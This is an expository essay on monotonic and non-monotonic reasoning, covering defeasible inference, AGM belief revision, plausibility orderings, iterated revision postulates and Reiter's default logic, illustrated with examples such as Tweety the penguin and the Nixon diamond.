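# Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Reasoning: When New Information Can Overturn a Stated Belief

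## What it means for a conclusion to stay established

In monotonic reasoning, new information never overturns a conclusion already drawn, while in non-monotonic reasoning it sometimes does. Aristotle wrote about generalizations that hold only "for the most part", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts, but for many centuries after him logicians worked almost entirely on deduction. Most formal systems for non-monotonic reasoning came in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when AI researchers tried to formalize common sense and found that deduction alone was not enough.

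In the textbook case, a friend tells Ann that Tweety is a bird, and Ann concludes that Tweety flies. The friend then adds that Tweety is a penguin, and Ann withdraws the conclusion. Everything the friend said was true, and Ann arguably made no mistake either, since birds usually fly and she had not yet heard that Tweety was a penguin. She withdraws the conclusion only because she has learned more.

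### Why deduction never does this

A possible world, as logicians use the phrase, is one complete way things might be. In it, every statement under discussion is either true or false. A set of statements S entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when C is true in every possible world in which all of S is true. Entailment in this sense is a monotonic consequence relation:

If S ⊨ C, and S is part of T, then T ⊨ C.

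If everything in T is true in a world, everything in S is true there too, because S is part of T. Since S entails C, C is also true in that world, so T entails C. Adding premises can only rule out worlds, so a conclusion that was true in all of them is still true in all that remain.

If a set of premises S guarantees a conclusion C, adding another premise cannot remove that guarantee. If it did, there would be a possible world where S and the new premise are true but C is false. Since S is true in that world, S alone could not have guaranteed C.

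For example, "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin" together entail "Tweety is a bird". The conclusion still follows if we add that Tweety lives in Edinburgh. It follows even if we add that Tweety is *not* a bird, although the premises then cannot all be true.

Ann's premises did not guarantee that Tweety flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferences like hers as ones whose conclusion is true in nearly all the situations that fit the premises, or in the most normal of them. The usual notation is A |~ B, read "from A, normally B". Monotonicity fails for these inferences. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" shrinks the set of worlds, as before, but the most normal worlds in the smaller set need not be among the most normal worlds in the larger one. Tweety is not a penguin in any of the most normal bird-worlds, so once Ann learns the species, she is considering worlds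 that her earlier conclusion did not take into account. From "bird and penguin", she would normally infer that Tweety does not fly.

A conclusion is defeasible if it is reasonable on present information but more information could give a person reason to withdraw it. Someone who drew only guaranteed conclusions would never have to withdraw any, but could say very little about the world. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of perception. A person believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey, which is a good reason even though walls can look grey without being so. In deductive logics, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that non-monotonic logics use a weaker standard, under which conclusions hold plausibly, probably or typically.

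Whether monotonicity is useful depends on the task. Engelfriet notes in *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics* that it lets a reasoner keep all old conclusions after learning something new, and work from part of the information without worrying about the rest. Marvin Minsky saw the same property as a defect. "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear," he wrote in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* in 1974, and he complained that this left no way to add information about which conclusions *not* to draw.

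### Three things that can stay put

So far, "staying established" has meant that adding premises to an inference never removes conclusions. The phrase can also mean that learning never removes knowledge, so a person's information only grows. Or it can mean that a statement, once true, stays true, which makes it a persistent statement. These three properties are easy to confuse, but each can fail while the other two hold.

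In the Tweety example, only Ann's inference fails. She still knows that Tweety is a bird, and now she also knows its species. She never *knew* that Tweety flies, because that was false and nobody can know something false. Tweety was already unable to fly when the friend made the first remark.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives a case in which learning something true removes knowledge. A driver knows that her car is in the parking lot, because she left it there. Then Doug, a reliable colleague, reports that he saw a car just like hers towed away. The towed car was somebody else's, and hers has not moved. What she knew is still true, and whatever she deduced from it (that the car is not at home, say) still follows. But after hearing Doug's true report, she no longer knows where her car is.

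The driver's memory of parking supports her belief only defeasibly, so monotonicity fails in this case too if the step from evidence to belief counts as a kind of consequence. The two failures are distinct only if "consequence" means what follows from the statements she accepts.

In 1973 Gilbert Harman published an argument, which he credited to Saul Kripke, that a person who knows something need not give it up when she meets evidence against it. Because she knows it is true, she can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, and she should disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading. So once she knows where her car is, she may disregard anything she is later told to the contrary, even in a phone call from the towing service. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, but they disagree about which step is wrong.

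Harman's answer was that getting the evidence changes what the person knows. The driver knows that any report like Doug's would be misleading, but she stops knowing this once he speaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists accepted this answer. It works less well for weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after a suspicious run of heads, but it would be dogmatic of her to ignore the run. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that knowing something puts a person in a position to know that all the evidence against it is misleading. For example, Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow, but she also realizes that if a trustworthy friend told her it was off, she would have no grounds for calling the friend's report misleading. Simpson's answer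 is compatible with Harman's central point, that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, and it seems the better explanation because it also covers weak evidence.

If Roy Sorensen's treatment of the surprise test is right, people can lose knowledge even without misleading evidence. A teacher announces a test for Monday, Wednesday or Friday, on a day the students will not know beforehand. By Thursday there has been no test. If the students still knew that the announcement was true, they would know that the test is on Friday, which would make the announcement false. So they no longer know that the announcement is true, although it may well be true and they have forgotten nothing.

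Persistence is the easiest of the three to break. Simpson describes Tammy, who knows that her car is in the driveway. Her husband then moves it to the street and tells her so. "The car is in the driveway" was true and is now false. No inference has gone wrong, and Tammy has lost no real knowledge, since she still knows where the car was when she parked it. Adding a time to the statement fixes the problem, because "the car is in the driveway at noon," if true, stays true. Statements about ignorance also need a time, but for a different reason. "Ann does not know what species Tweety is" becomes false when Ann learns the species, even though Tweety has not changed.

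If a person's information only grows, then once she knows a persistent statement, she will continue to know it. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, treat a person as knowing whatever is true in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one. She has perfect recall if she never readmits a course of events she once ruled out. Suppose a person with perfect recall knows a persistent statement today. Every course of events she will think possible tomorrow is one she thinks possible today. The statement is true today in all of those, and because it is persistent, it will still be true in them tomorrow, so she will still know it. Both *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators* (2018) and *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) state this result, using "stable" for "persistent".

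A conclusion is guaranteed to stay established only if the statement is dated and the reasoner has perfect recall. Tammy's statement does not persist because it is undated. The driver who listens to Doug readmits worlds in which a truck took her car, which perfect recall forbids. Engelfriet restricts one of his logics to knowledge that only increases. He writes that this restriction is acceptable when the reasoning is about a fixed situation, and that it means the person can neither forget nor revise what she knows.

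### Probabilities over worlds

Ann could also be more or less confident in her opinion about Tweety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an approach in which a person assigns a probability to each possible world. These probabilities can't be negative, and they sum to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. Ann's prior is the set of probabilities she has before taking in some information, and her posterior is the set she has afterwards.

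The standard rule for getting from one to the other is conditionalization. On learning E, where E is everything she has just learned, she drops every world incompatible with E to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. In symbols, her new probability for A is

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

which makes sense only if E had some probability to start with.

Suppose Ann thinks that Tweety must be one of four birds. She learns that it swims, and later that it is not a penguin.

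| What Tweety is | Prior | After "it swims" | After "it is not a penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (flies, does not swim) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck (flies, swims) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Penguin (does not fly, swims) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kiwi (neither) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| *Probability that Tweety flies* | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |

At the first step, the two swimmers, the penguin and the duck, have a total probability of 0.25, so Ann divides each one's probability by 0.25. The penguin remains one and a half times as likely as the duck because both birds swim. The arithmetic would be the same if the friend were wrong that Tweety swims.

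Ann's opinion about flying falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and then rises to 1. Meanwhile, the number of worlds she takes seriously falls from four to two to one, and she never brings back a world she has ruled out. Her opinion reverses direction even though her information only grows. This is easy to miss if one thinks of "changing one's mind" as a single thing.

### It depends what goes on the record

People often call mathematics monotonic and medicine and law non-monotonic, with some justification. Euclid's axioms will always entail the same theorems, while a new test result can overturn a diagnosis. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1949 that a judge has to decide on the facts the two parties choose to present, and that further circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the case meets the textbook definition of one.

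Whether a subject is monotonic depends on what people record about it. The statement "On Tuesday's tests, pneumonia was the best diagnosis" stays true whatever Wednesday's tests show, so a file of dated diagnoses only gets longer. A list of open problems in geometry, however, gets shorter each time someone proves one. The consequences of fixed axioms don't change, but a mathematician may have to give up her belief that she has proved one if she finds a gap in the argument.

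In *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) discuss an online shopping cart. Several computers keep copies of the cart, and messages reach them in different orders. If each computer records only what is in the cart, a book may stay there when "delete the book" arrives before "add the book". The common remedy is to record two lists, one of everything the customer ever added and one of everything she ever deleted. Both lists only grow, so the computers can merge their copies at any time. At checkout, however, a computer must subtract the deletions from the additions, and to do so correctly it must be sure that no message is still on its way.

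Hellerstein and Alvaro find the same divide between two very similar questions about a network. Whether a path exists between two points is a monotonic question, because once a partial map shows a path, no later map can remove it. Whether *no* path exists is non-monotonic, because any new link might create one, so a computer can't be certain of the answer until it has information from all the others. They add that monotonic programs give the same answer whatever order the information arrives in, so machines that eventually share all their information will agree. If a program withdraws earlier answers, its final state can depend on that order.

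People are often in the same position as those machines, which raises two questions. The first is how a person should give up a belief. She might keep her logic deductive and revise the premises, adopt a logic with default rules such as "birds fly, barring signs to the contrary", so that new information can overturn a conclusion without any change to the premises, or hold probabilities instead of flat beliefs, as Ann does in the table. The second is whether people who revise their beliefs well will end up agreeing. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior have equal posteriors for an event once those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. It is not obvious which of the three approaches are compatible with his theorem.

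## The case for keeping logic monotonic and revising the premises

Ann can keep ordinary deductive logic and still explain why she no longer believes that Tweety flies. She had assumed that Tweety was a normal bird, and normal birds fly. Those premises still entail that Tweety flies, but she dropped the first one when she learned that Tweety was a penguin. On this view, people change their minds by changing their premises, while the conclusions that follow from a given set of premises stay the same.

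### Implication and inference

Gilbert Harman made the best-known argument for this view, most fully in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He distinguishes implication, a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone has thought about them, from inference, which is something a person does when she changes her beliefs. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, in which people drop old beliefs as well as add new ones.

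His main example is modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q. The principle has no exceptions, but someone who believes p and "if p then q" should not always come to believe q. If q is absurd, she should give up one of the other two beliefs instead. Suppose a woman believes that every bird flies and that the animal on her table is a bird, and then sees it walk off the edge and drop to the floor. Deductive logic is enough to show that she must give up at least one of her beliefs, but not to determine which one.

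Even when q is sensible, adding it to one's beliefs may be pointless. Harman notes that anyone who can add could keep adding 1 to larger and larger numbers and memorize every result, but he thinks it would be irrational to fill one's memory this way.

If he is right, Minsky's complaint that theorems never disappear has an easy answer. A person who no longer believes a theorem can drop an axiom. Monotonicity guarantees that the theorem still follows from the old axioms, but nobody has to keep those axioms.

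David Israel made a similar charge against AI researchers in 1980, the year several of the main non-monotonic systems appeared. In *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, he called the work impressive but said its motivation rested on "a confusion of proof-theoretic with epistemological issues". Proof theory is about what one can derive from given axioms, and epistemology is about what a person has good reason to believe.

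Chan (1992), in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, argues that some readers missed Israel's point by taking him to be complaining about the name, as if logic had to be monotonic by definition. Israel thought that no logic could settle what to believe, because only the procedures of science can do that. Chan replies that default rules are meant only to let a person extend her beliefs using generalizations like "typically, birds fly", not to replace science. This seems a fair reply to Israel's broader claim, but it doesn't show that Ann needs a special logic to describe what she did.

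Israel also argued that default systems would break down in practice. These systems check that a new assumption is consistent with everything a person already believes. But any sensible person believes that some of her beliefs are false, so her beliefs can't all be true together. Chan answers that she need only believe that some of them are *possibly* or *probably* false. Even if Israel is right, his argument gives little support to the view that people should revise their premises, because the leading theory of premise revision also requires consistent beliefs.

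### The four-colour theorem

The view looks most convincing in mathematics. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions. This works with four neighbours, but with five he sometimes needed two swaps, and he overlooked that they can interfere with each other, as they do on a map Heawood drew.

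What followed from the axioms of mathematics didn't change in those eleven years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, so it had followed from the axioms all along. Mathematicians believed it in 1880 because of a faulty proof, and by 1891 they had gone back to treating it as unproved. They had given up the premise that Kempe's argument was sound, but Heawood kept the swapping technique and used it to prove that five colours are always enough.

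A defender of non-monotonic logic could accept all of this. Kempe's case shows that people can revise their beliefs about a subject in which consequence is monotonic, so a change of mind is not by itself evidence of a non-monotonic logic. But Kempe made a mistake in an attempted deduction, while Ann was not attempting a deduction and arguably made no mistake.

### Which premises should go?

Someone who revises their premises needs to know which ones to revise. The standard theory is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. They studied how to remove a statement from a body of statements, and how to add one that may conflict with the rest. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the problem through changes in legal codes, where repealing one law may mean repealing others that imply it.

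A person's belief set K contains all the statements she accepts and everything that follows from them. Nobody has beliefs like that, as Harman's sums show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Isaac Levi's answer was that a belief set contains what a person is *committed* to believing, which is much more than she actually believes. There are three ways to change it:

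- Expansion, K + A, adds A and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A, along with enough other beliefs that A no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ A, adds A and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Contraction, the removal of a belief, is the hard operation. Suppose Ann believes that Tweety is a bird, that if Tweety is a bird then it flies, and therefore that it flies. If she removes only the last belief, the first two still imply it. She has to give up one of them as well, and logic alone doesn't determine which. The AGM method takes the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted statement, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Gärdenfors suggested judging the subsets by how useful their beliefs are in explanations, so that a person would normally give up a single fact before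 a law of nature.

Revision then comes from a formula known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

To revise by A, a reasoner first gives up not-A and then adds A. The order matters because if Ann added "Tweety does not fly" while she still believed that it flies, her belief set would contain a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so she would be committed to all of them and could not recover her earlier beliefs from the resulting set.

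The postulates below are AGM's basic conditions on revision. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is part of".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ A is a belief set | She accepts whatever follows from her new beliefs |
| Success | A ∈ K ∗ A | She believes the news |
| Inclusion | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | She adds nothing beyond what the news and her old beliefs imply |
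| Preservation | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K ∗ A | If the news is consistent with her beliefs, she keeps them all |
| Consistency | K ∗ A is consistent if A is | She ends up with a contradiction only if the news is one |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the news makes no difference |

Two further postulates cover news that comes in two parts, A and B. Together they imply that if B is consistent with what Ann believes after revising by A, then revising by "A and B" gives the same result as revising by A and then adding B without removing any beliefs.

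The Success postulate lets the latest report override any amount of earlier experience, as van Benthem and Smets (2015) point out in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*. Some later theories allow a person to reject new information. In one of Makinson's, she rejects anything that conflicts with her core beliefs.

The most disputed AGM postulate is Recovery, which concerns contraction, or giving up a belief. Under Recovery, someone who gives up A and then accepts it again gets back everything she believed before. This seems right for a person who loses and then regains her belief that she has a dollar in her pocket. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When a friend tells him the book is a novel, he gives up the belief that she had any children. A reliable source then tells him that she did have a child.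 Under Recovery, he must go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for either is a novel.

This is a serious problem for AGM contraction, but AGM revision doesn't need Recovery. Van Benthem and Smets cite a theorem by Gärdenfors that the Levi identity gives a revision satisfying all six postulates in the table even if the contraction violates Recovery.

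Closure makes the four-colour case hard for AGM to explain. The four-colour theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, so any belief set that contains the axioms also contains the theorem. In AGM terms, then, the mathematicians of 1890 could not have given up the theorem without giving up an axiom. Levi could say that they were committed to the theorem throughout and merely failed to see why, but even if that is true, AGM does not account for the episode. Harman's distinction explains this case, the best example of premise revision, better than AGM does.

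### Ranking the possibilities

Adam Grove showed in 1988 how to represent AGM revision with possible worlds. In his model, a person ranks worlds from most to least plausible and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When she learns A, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true.

She needs the ranking because crossing out worlds is not enough when she learns something that contradicts her beliefs, as van Benthem (2004) explains in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*. Suppose she believes that p is false, so p is false in every world she takes seriously. If she then learns that p is true and crosses those worlds out, she has none left, and she ends up believing everything, including contradictions. With a ranking, she can turn to worlds she had considered less likely.

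Suppose Ann thinks Tweety is most plausibly a sparrow, less plausibly a penguin, and least plausibly a duck. She starts by believing that Tweety is a sparrow, so she believes it flies and does not swim. Her friend then tells her that it swims. Under the Levi identity, she responds in two steps.

| Step | Worlds she takes seriously | Her belief about flying |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Sparrow | It flies |
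| She gives up "Tweety does not swim" | Sparrow, penguin | None |
| She adds "Tweety swims" | Penguin | It does not fly |

To give up "Tweety does not swim", she has to treat at least one world where Tweety swims as possible, and the most plausible is the one where Tweety is a penguin. When she then adds "Tweety swims", she rules out the sparrow, which leaves the penguin. If her friend had said instead that Tweety swims and is not a penguin, she would have concluded that Tweety is a duck and still believed that Tweety flies, though for a new reason.

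In the earlier table, which used probabilities, learning that Tweety swims left Ann 40% confident that it flies. Here she flatly believes that it doesn't. A plausibility order ranks the penguin above the duck but doesn't record how small the gap is.

In this model, if the news is true in some of the worlds Ann already takes seriously, she keeps those worlds and drops the rest. Anything true in all the original worlds is still true in the ones she keeps, so she loses no beliefs, as Preservation requires. Grove proved that the revisions a person can make by following a plausibility order are exactly those that satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

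All of this assumes that Tweety stays the same while Ann learns about it. If the world changes, she needs a different rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If she learns that it is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if she learns that somebody has *since* put a book on the table, the magazine may still be there, so she should not draw that conclusion. Katsuno and Mendelzon solved this by attaching a time to each statement, which also made "the car is in the driveway" persistent.

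### Changing your mind more than once

Two people can hold the same beliefs and still react differently to the same news. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A person's belief set is therefore not enough to predict their next change of mind. Their plausibility order is enough, but after that change they need a new order for the one that follows.

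The AGM postulates put almost no limits on the new order. Suppose Ann ranks the sparrow first, the penguin second and the duck third, and then hears that Tweety is a duck. She moves the duck to the top. Her friend then admits to having looked at the wrong bird and says Tweety is not a duck. Ann should surely go back to believing Tweety is a sparrow. But AGM allows her to have swapped the sparrow and the penguin when she moved the duck, in which case she now believes Tweety is a penguin, even though she has heard nothing about penguins.

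Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997 to rule out this sort of thing. They apply when a person learns A and then learns B:

1. If B implies A, learning A first makes no difference to what she ends up believing.
2. If B contradicts A, learning A first makes no difference either.
3. If learning B alone would have led her to believe A, she still believes A after learning both.
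4. If learning B alone would not have led her to reject A, she doesn't reject A after learning both.

In terms of worlds, learning A doesn't change the order among the A-worlds or the order among the other worlds. No A-world drops in the order relative to a world where A is false. In the duck example, the second postulate requires Ann to return to her belief about the sparrow.

That postulate can make people give up too much. Suppose a woman with no opinions about Tweety hears that it swims and lives in Edinburgh, and then hears that it does *not* live in Edinburgh. The second report contradicts the first, so she ends up as if she had never heard the first one, and she loses her belief that Tweety swims. That seems wrong, since nobody has cast doubt on the swimming. If she instead treats the first report as two separate pieces of news and takes them in one after the other, she gives up only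 the part about Edinburgh. The postulates therefore work better if someone has already divided the news into its natural parts, but they provide no way of doing so.

The four postulates also leave some choices open. If Ann first hears that Tweety swims and then that it is not a penguin, they allow her either to conclude that it is a duck or to go back to believing it is a sparrow and stop believing that it swims. The first response comes from a radical upgrade, in which she moves every swimming world above the rest, and the second from a conservative upgrade, in which she moves only the most plausible swimming world.

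### The exceptions nobody can list

If Ann's logic is deductive, she needs true premises that imply that Tweety flies. "All birds fly" is false. "All birds fly except penguins" is also false, because ostriches don't fly either, and even a list of every flightless species would leave out birds with broken wings. The difficulty of listing every exception is called the qualification problem. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, gives the example of a man who says that a cup will fall when he lets go of it. It might stick to his fingers, someone might catch it, or a gust of wind might carry it upwards. He would admit these possibilities if asked, but he had none of them in mind, and he could never have listed them all.

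In a 1982 address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Minsky used flightless birds, including dead ones, to argue that logic was unsuitable for common sense. According to *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), he meant non-monotonic logic too. Such exceptions are therefore a problem for both kinds of logic, though they seem to cause the most trouble for people who want to keep logic monotonic, because a default rule can leave its exceptions unstated.

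Their best reply is that Ann can use three premises instead of a list: Tweety is a bird, birds that are normal in the relevant respect fly, and Tweety is normal in that respect. These imply that Tweety flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, and remembers that penguins can't fly, it follows that Tweety is not normal in that respect, so she gives up the third premise. She keeps the generalization about normal birds, which was never false. If she instead learns that Tweety has a broken wing, she can give up the same premise, even if she has never thought about broken wings.

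Perlis breaks the Tweety inference into similar steps. In one, the reasoner jumps from the tentative idea that Tweety flies to the plain belief that it does. In a later one, the reasoner corrects this by suppressing the belief and marking Tweety as atypical. The three-premise version has the advantage of making Ann's assumption explicit. Nutter, in *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, complains that non-monotonic systems lose the distinction between fully justified inferences and reasonable presumptions. Ann can keep the distinction by remembering which of her premises is the presumption.

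Sometimes new information conflicts with a whole group of these assumptions without showing which are false. In the version of Perlis's example that Chan discusses, a zookeeper called Bob has ten eagles, all healthy according to his records. A laboratory tells him that some of them have a virus and can't fly, but it has mixed up the blood samples. Bob had assumed that each eagle was normal, so he must now give up at least one of those ten assumptions, and he has no reason to pick one over another. If he ranks worlds by how few eagles are sick, the most plausible ones are the ten in which exactly one eagle is sick. He then believes that nine of the eagles can fly, but he doesn't believe of any particular eagle that it can.

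This may seem too cautious, since he still refuses to open any of the cages. Perlis took that refusal to show that Bob believes of each eagle that it can fly, while also believing that some can't. Chan shows that the refusal makes sense even if Bob has no settled belief about any single eagle. If a closed cage does a sick eagle no harm, Bob does better to keep it closed unless he is *certain* that the eagle is sick.

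A harder question is where the assumption of normality comes from. Ann keeps meeting new birds, and each time she needs a new premise that this one is normal. If her policy is to assume so until she hears otherwise, she is following a default rule. She could instead build the policy into her plausibility order by ranking worlds with normal birds above worlds with abnormal ones. Then, when she learns that something is a bird, she moves to worlds in which it flies, and her logic remains deductive. But the order now serves the same purpose as the default rule, and there is an exact translation between AGM revision and one kind of non-monotonic consequence. The reply solves the problem of listing exceptions, but it doesn't show that Ann could manage without something very much like "birds normally fly".

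### When consistent news undermines a belief

Preservation in effect requires Ann to keep all her beliefs unless new information contradicts them. Pollock's grey wall example is a problem for this principle. Suppose a woman believes a wall is grey only because it looks grey, and then learns that the lamp in the room makes everything look grey. This doesn't contradict her belief, so Preservation seems to require her to keep it, although she has lost her only reason for it.

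Defenders of AGM can answer this as they answer the qualification problem. She was also assuming that the light was normal, and the news contradicts that assumption. Preservation applies only to news that contradicts none of her beliefs, so it doesn't apply here. She may never have thought about the lamp, but on Levi's reading a belief set is about commitments, and she was relying on the light being normal when she trusted her eyes.

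Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly gave a harder case in 2012, using two characters invented by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose a manager has good evidence that one of her employees, Nogot, owns a Ford, and slight evidence that another, Havit, does. She isn't quite ready to accept that Nogot owns one, but she accepts that one or the other of them does. Then she learns that Nogot doesn't. This contradicts nothing she had accepted, so under Preservation she keeps the belief that one of them owns a Ford and has to conclude that Havit does. But nearly all her evidence was about Nogot, and it would be more natural for her to stop believing that either of them owns one.

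This time the news contradicts no obvious hidden assumption. A defender of Preservation can say instead that the manager never accepted that either Nogot or Havit owns a Ford. If she had, she would have been ready to conclude that Havit owns one once she ruled out Nogot. Since she isn't ready to do that, she only thought it very likely that one of them did.

This reply is consistent, but it makes belief very demanding. A person would count as believing something only if she were prepared to keep believing it after any news that didn't contradict her other beliefs, and many everyday beliefs would fail that test. Someone who thinks the manager did believe it and was right to stop has to give up Preservation.

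## The case for a logic that withdraws conclusions

When Ann learns that Tweety is a penguin, she stops believing that Tweety flies, but she still believes her premises: that Tweety is a bird, that birds usually fly and that penguins don't. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor accept this description of such cases in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). Those who say Ann revised her premises claim that she dropped "Tweety is normal", but she had assumed that only because nobody had told her otherwise. Defenders of non-monotonic logic think a theory of good inference should cover when people may make such assumptions and when they must give them up.

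People often act on conclusions that they might later have to withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a travel agent who looks up direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there aren't any. The database doesn't state that there are no such flights, so the agent is assuming that it lists every flight. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) gives the example of looking for Professor Jones, who likes an espresso in the campus café after lunch. It is one o'clock, so you head for the café, and you change your mind only when you meet a crowd leaving the building because of a fire alarm. If you had waited for proof that nothing unusual was happening, you would never have set off.

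Pollock argues that people could not get by without some assumptions of this kind. If you look at one clock tower, then turn to another and report that the two clocks agree, you are assuming that the first clock didn't jump while you turned. In his view, you can't learn from experience that things tend to stay as they are, because to observe that your chair keeps its shape, you have to recognize it as the same chair, and you do that partly by its shape. He concludes that a presumption of stability has to be a basic part of reasoning.

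Some default assumptions are not guesses about what is probable. Antoniou's example is the presumption of innocence. A court assumes the accused is innocent until it has evidence to the contrary, and it would have reason to do so even if most defendants were guilty, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

### Reiter's default rules

Erik Sandewall proposed rules of the form "A and unless B, then C" in 1972. The best-known version is Raymond Reiter's default logic, which he published in 1980. In the report that preceded it, Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default rule has three parts:

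prerequisite : justification / conclusion

Someone who accepts the prerequisite may draw the conclusion, provided the justification is consistent with what she accepts. ("Justification" is a confusing name, since she needs no evidence for it.) Ann's rule is

Tweety is a bird : Tweety flies / Tweety flies

The hard part is deciding what the justification must be consistent with. Ann's facts alone are not enough, because a conclusion she draws by one default may conflict with the justification of another. Reiter's answer was that it must be consistent with the whole set of statements she ends up accepting. He called such a set an extension. To test whether a set E is an extension, Ann does the following:

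1. She starts with her facts.
2. She adds whatever follows deductively.
3. She adds the conclusion of any default whose prerequisite she has reached and whose justification is consistent with E.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until she gets nothing new.

If she ends up with exactly E, then E is an extension. She has to guess E before she can test it, which is awkward, but the Tweety example has only two candidates to try each time. The table leaves out each set's deductive consequences.

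| Ann's facts | Set she tests | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Bird | Flying is consistent with the set, so she uses the default and gets "flies" | Not an extension |
| Bird | Bird, flies | She uses the default and gets the same set back | Extension |
| Bird, penguin, no penguin flies | Bird, penguin, doesn't fly | Flying is inconsistent with the set, so she can't use the default, and she gets the same set back | Extension |
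| Bird, penguin, no penguin flies | Bird, penguin, doesn't fly, flies | The set contradicts itself, so she can't use the default, and she never gets "flies" | Not an extension |

Ann uses the same default rule throughout and only adds facts, yet "Tweety flies" is in her extension before she learns that Tweety is a penguin and is no longer in it afterwards.

This works because "no penguin flies" is a strict rule. If Ann instead has a second default, that penguins normally don't fly, she gets two extensions, one where she uses the bird rule and Tweety flies, and one where she uses the penguin rule and it doesn't. Reiter's definition gives her no reason to prefer the penguin rule. She can write the exception into the bird rule ("birds fly, unless they are penguins"), but then she has to list exceptions again. Or she can follow the Specificity Principle, which gives priority to the rule about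 the narrower class. Later versions of default logic rank the rules for this purpose.

Some sets of defaults have no extension. One example is the rule "if nothing rules out that the beach is empty, conclude that it isn't empty". If Ann uses it, her conclusion rules out its justification, so she shouldn't have used it. If she doesn't use it, nothing rules out an empty beach, so she should use it. An extension always exists when every default has the same statement as its justification and its conclusion, as Ann's bird rule does.

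### The Nixon diamond

Specificity doesn't always settle a conflict. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

Nixon is a Quaker : Nixon is a pacifist / Nixon is a pacifist

Nixon is a Republican : Nixon is not a pacifist / Nixon is not a pacifist

Suppose Ann tests the set that contains only the two facts about Nixon. Both justifications are consistent with it, so she draws both conclusions and gets a different set back. If she adds "Nixon is a pacifist", she can use only the Quaker rule, and she gets back the set she tested. If she instead adds "Nixon is not a pacifist", she can use only the Republican rule, and she again gets back the set she tested. So there are two extensions. Neither group is a subclass of the other, so Ann can't choose between the rules by picking the more specific one.

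On the cautious, or sceptical, reading, Ann accepts only what is in every extension, so she has no opinion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. On the bold, or credulous, reading, she accepts whatever is in at least one extension. Taken literally, this would have her believe both that he was a pacifist and that he wasn't. It makes more sense to treat the bold reading as a list of positions she could reasonably hold and have her pick one on other grounds, which is useful when she has to act. For forming beliefs, the cautious reading seems better. If you are in a windowless room and Jones comes in and says it is raining, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, says it isn't, you should not form a belief about whether it is raining.

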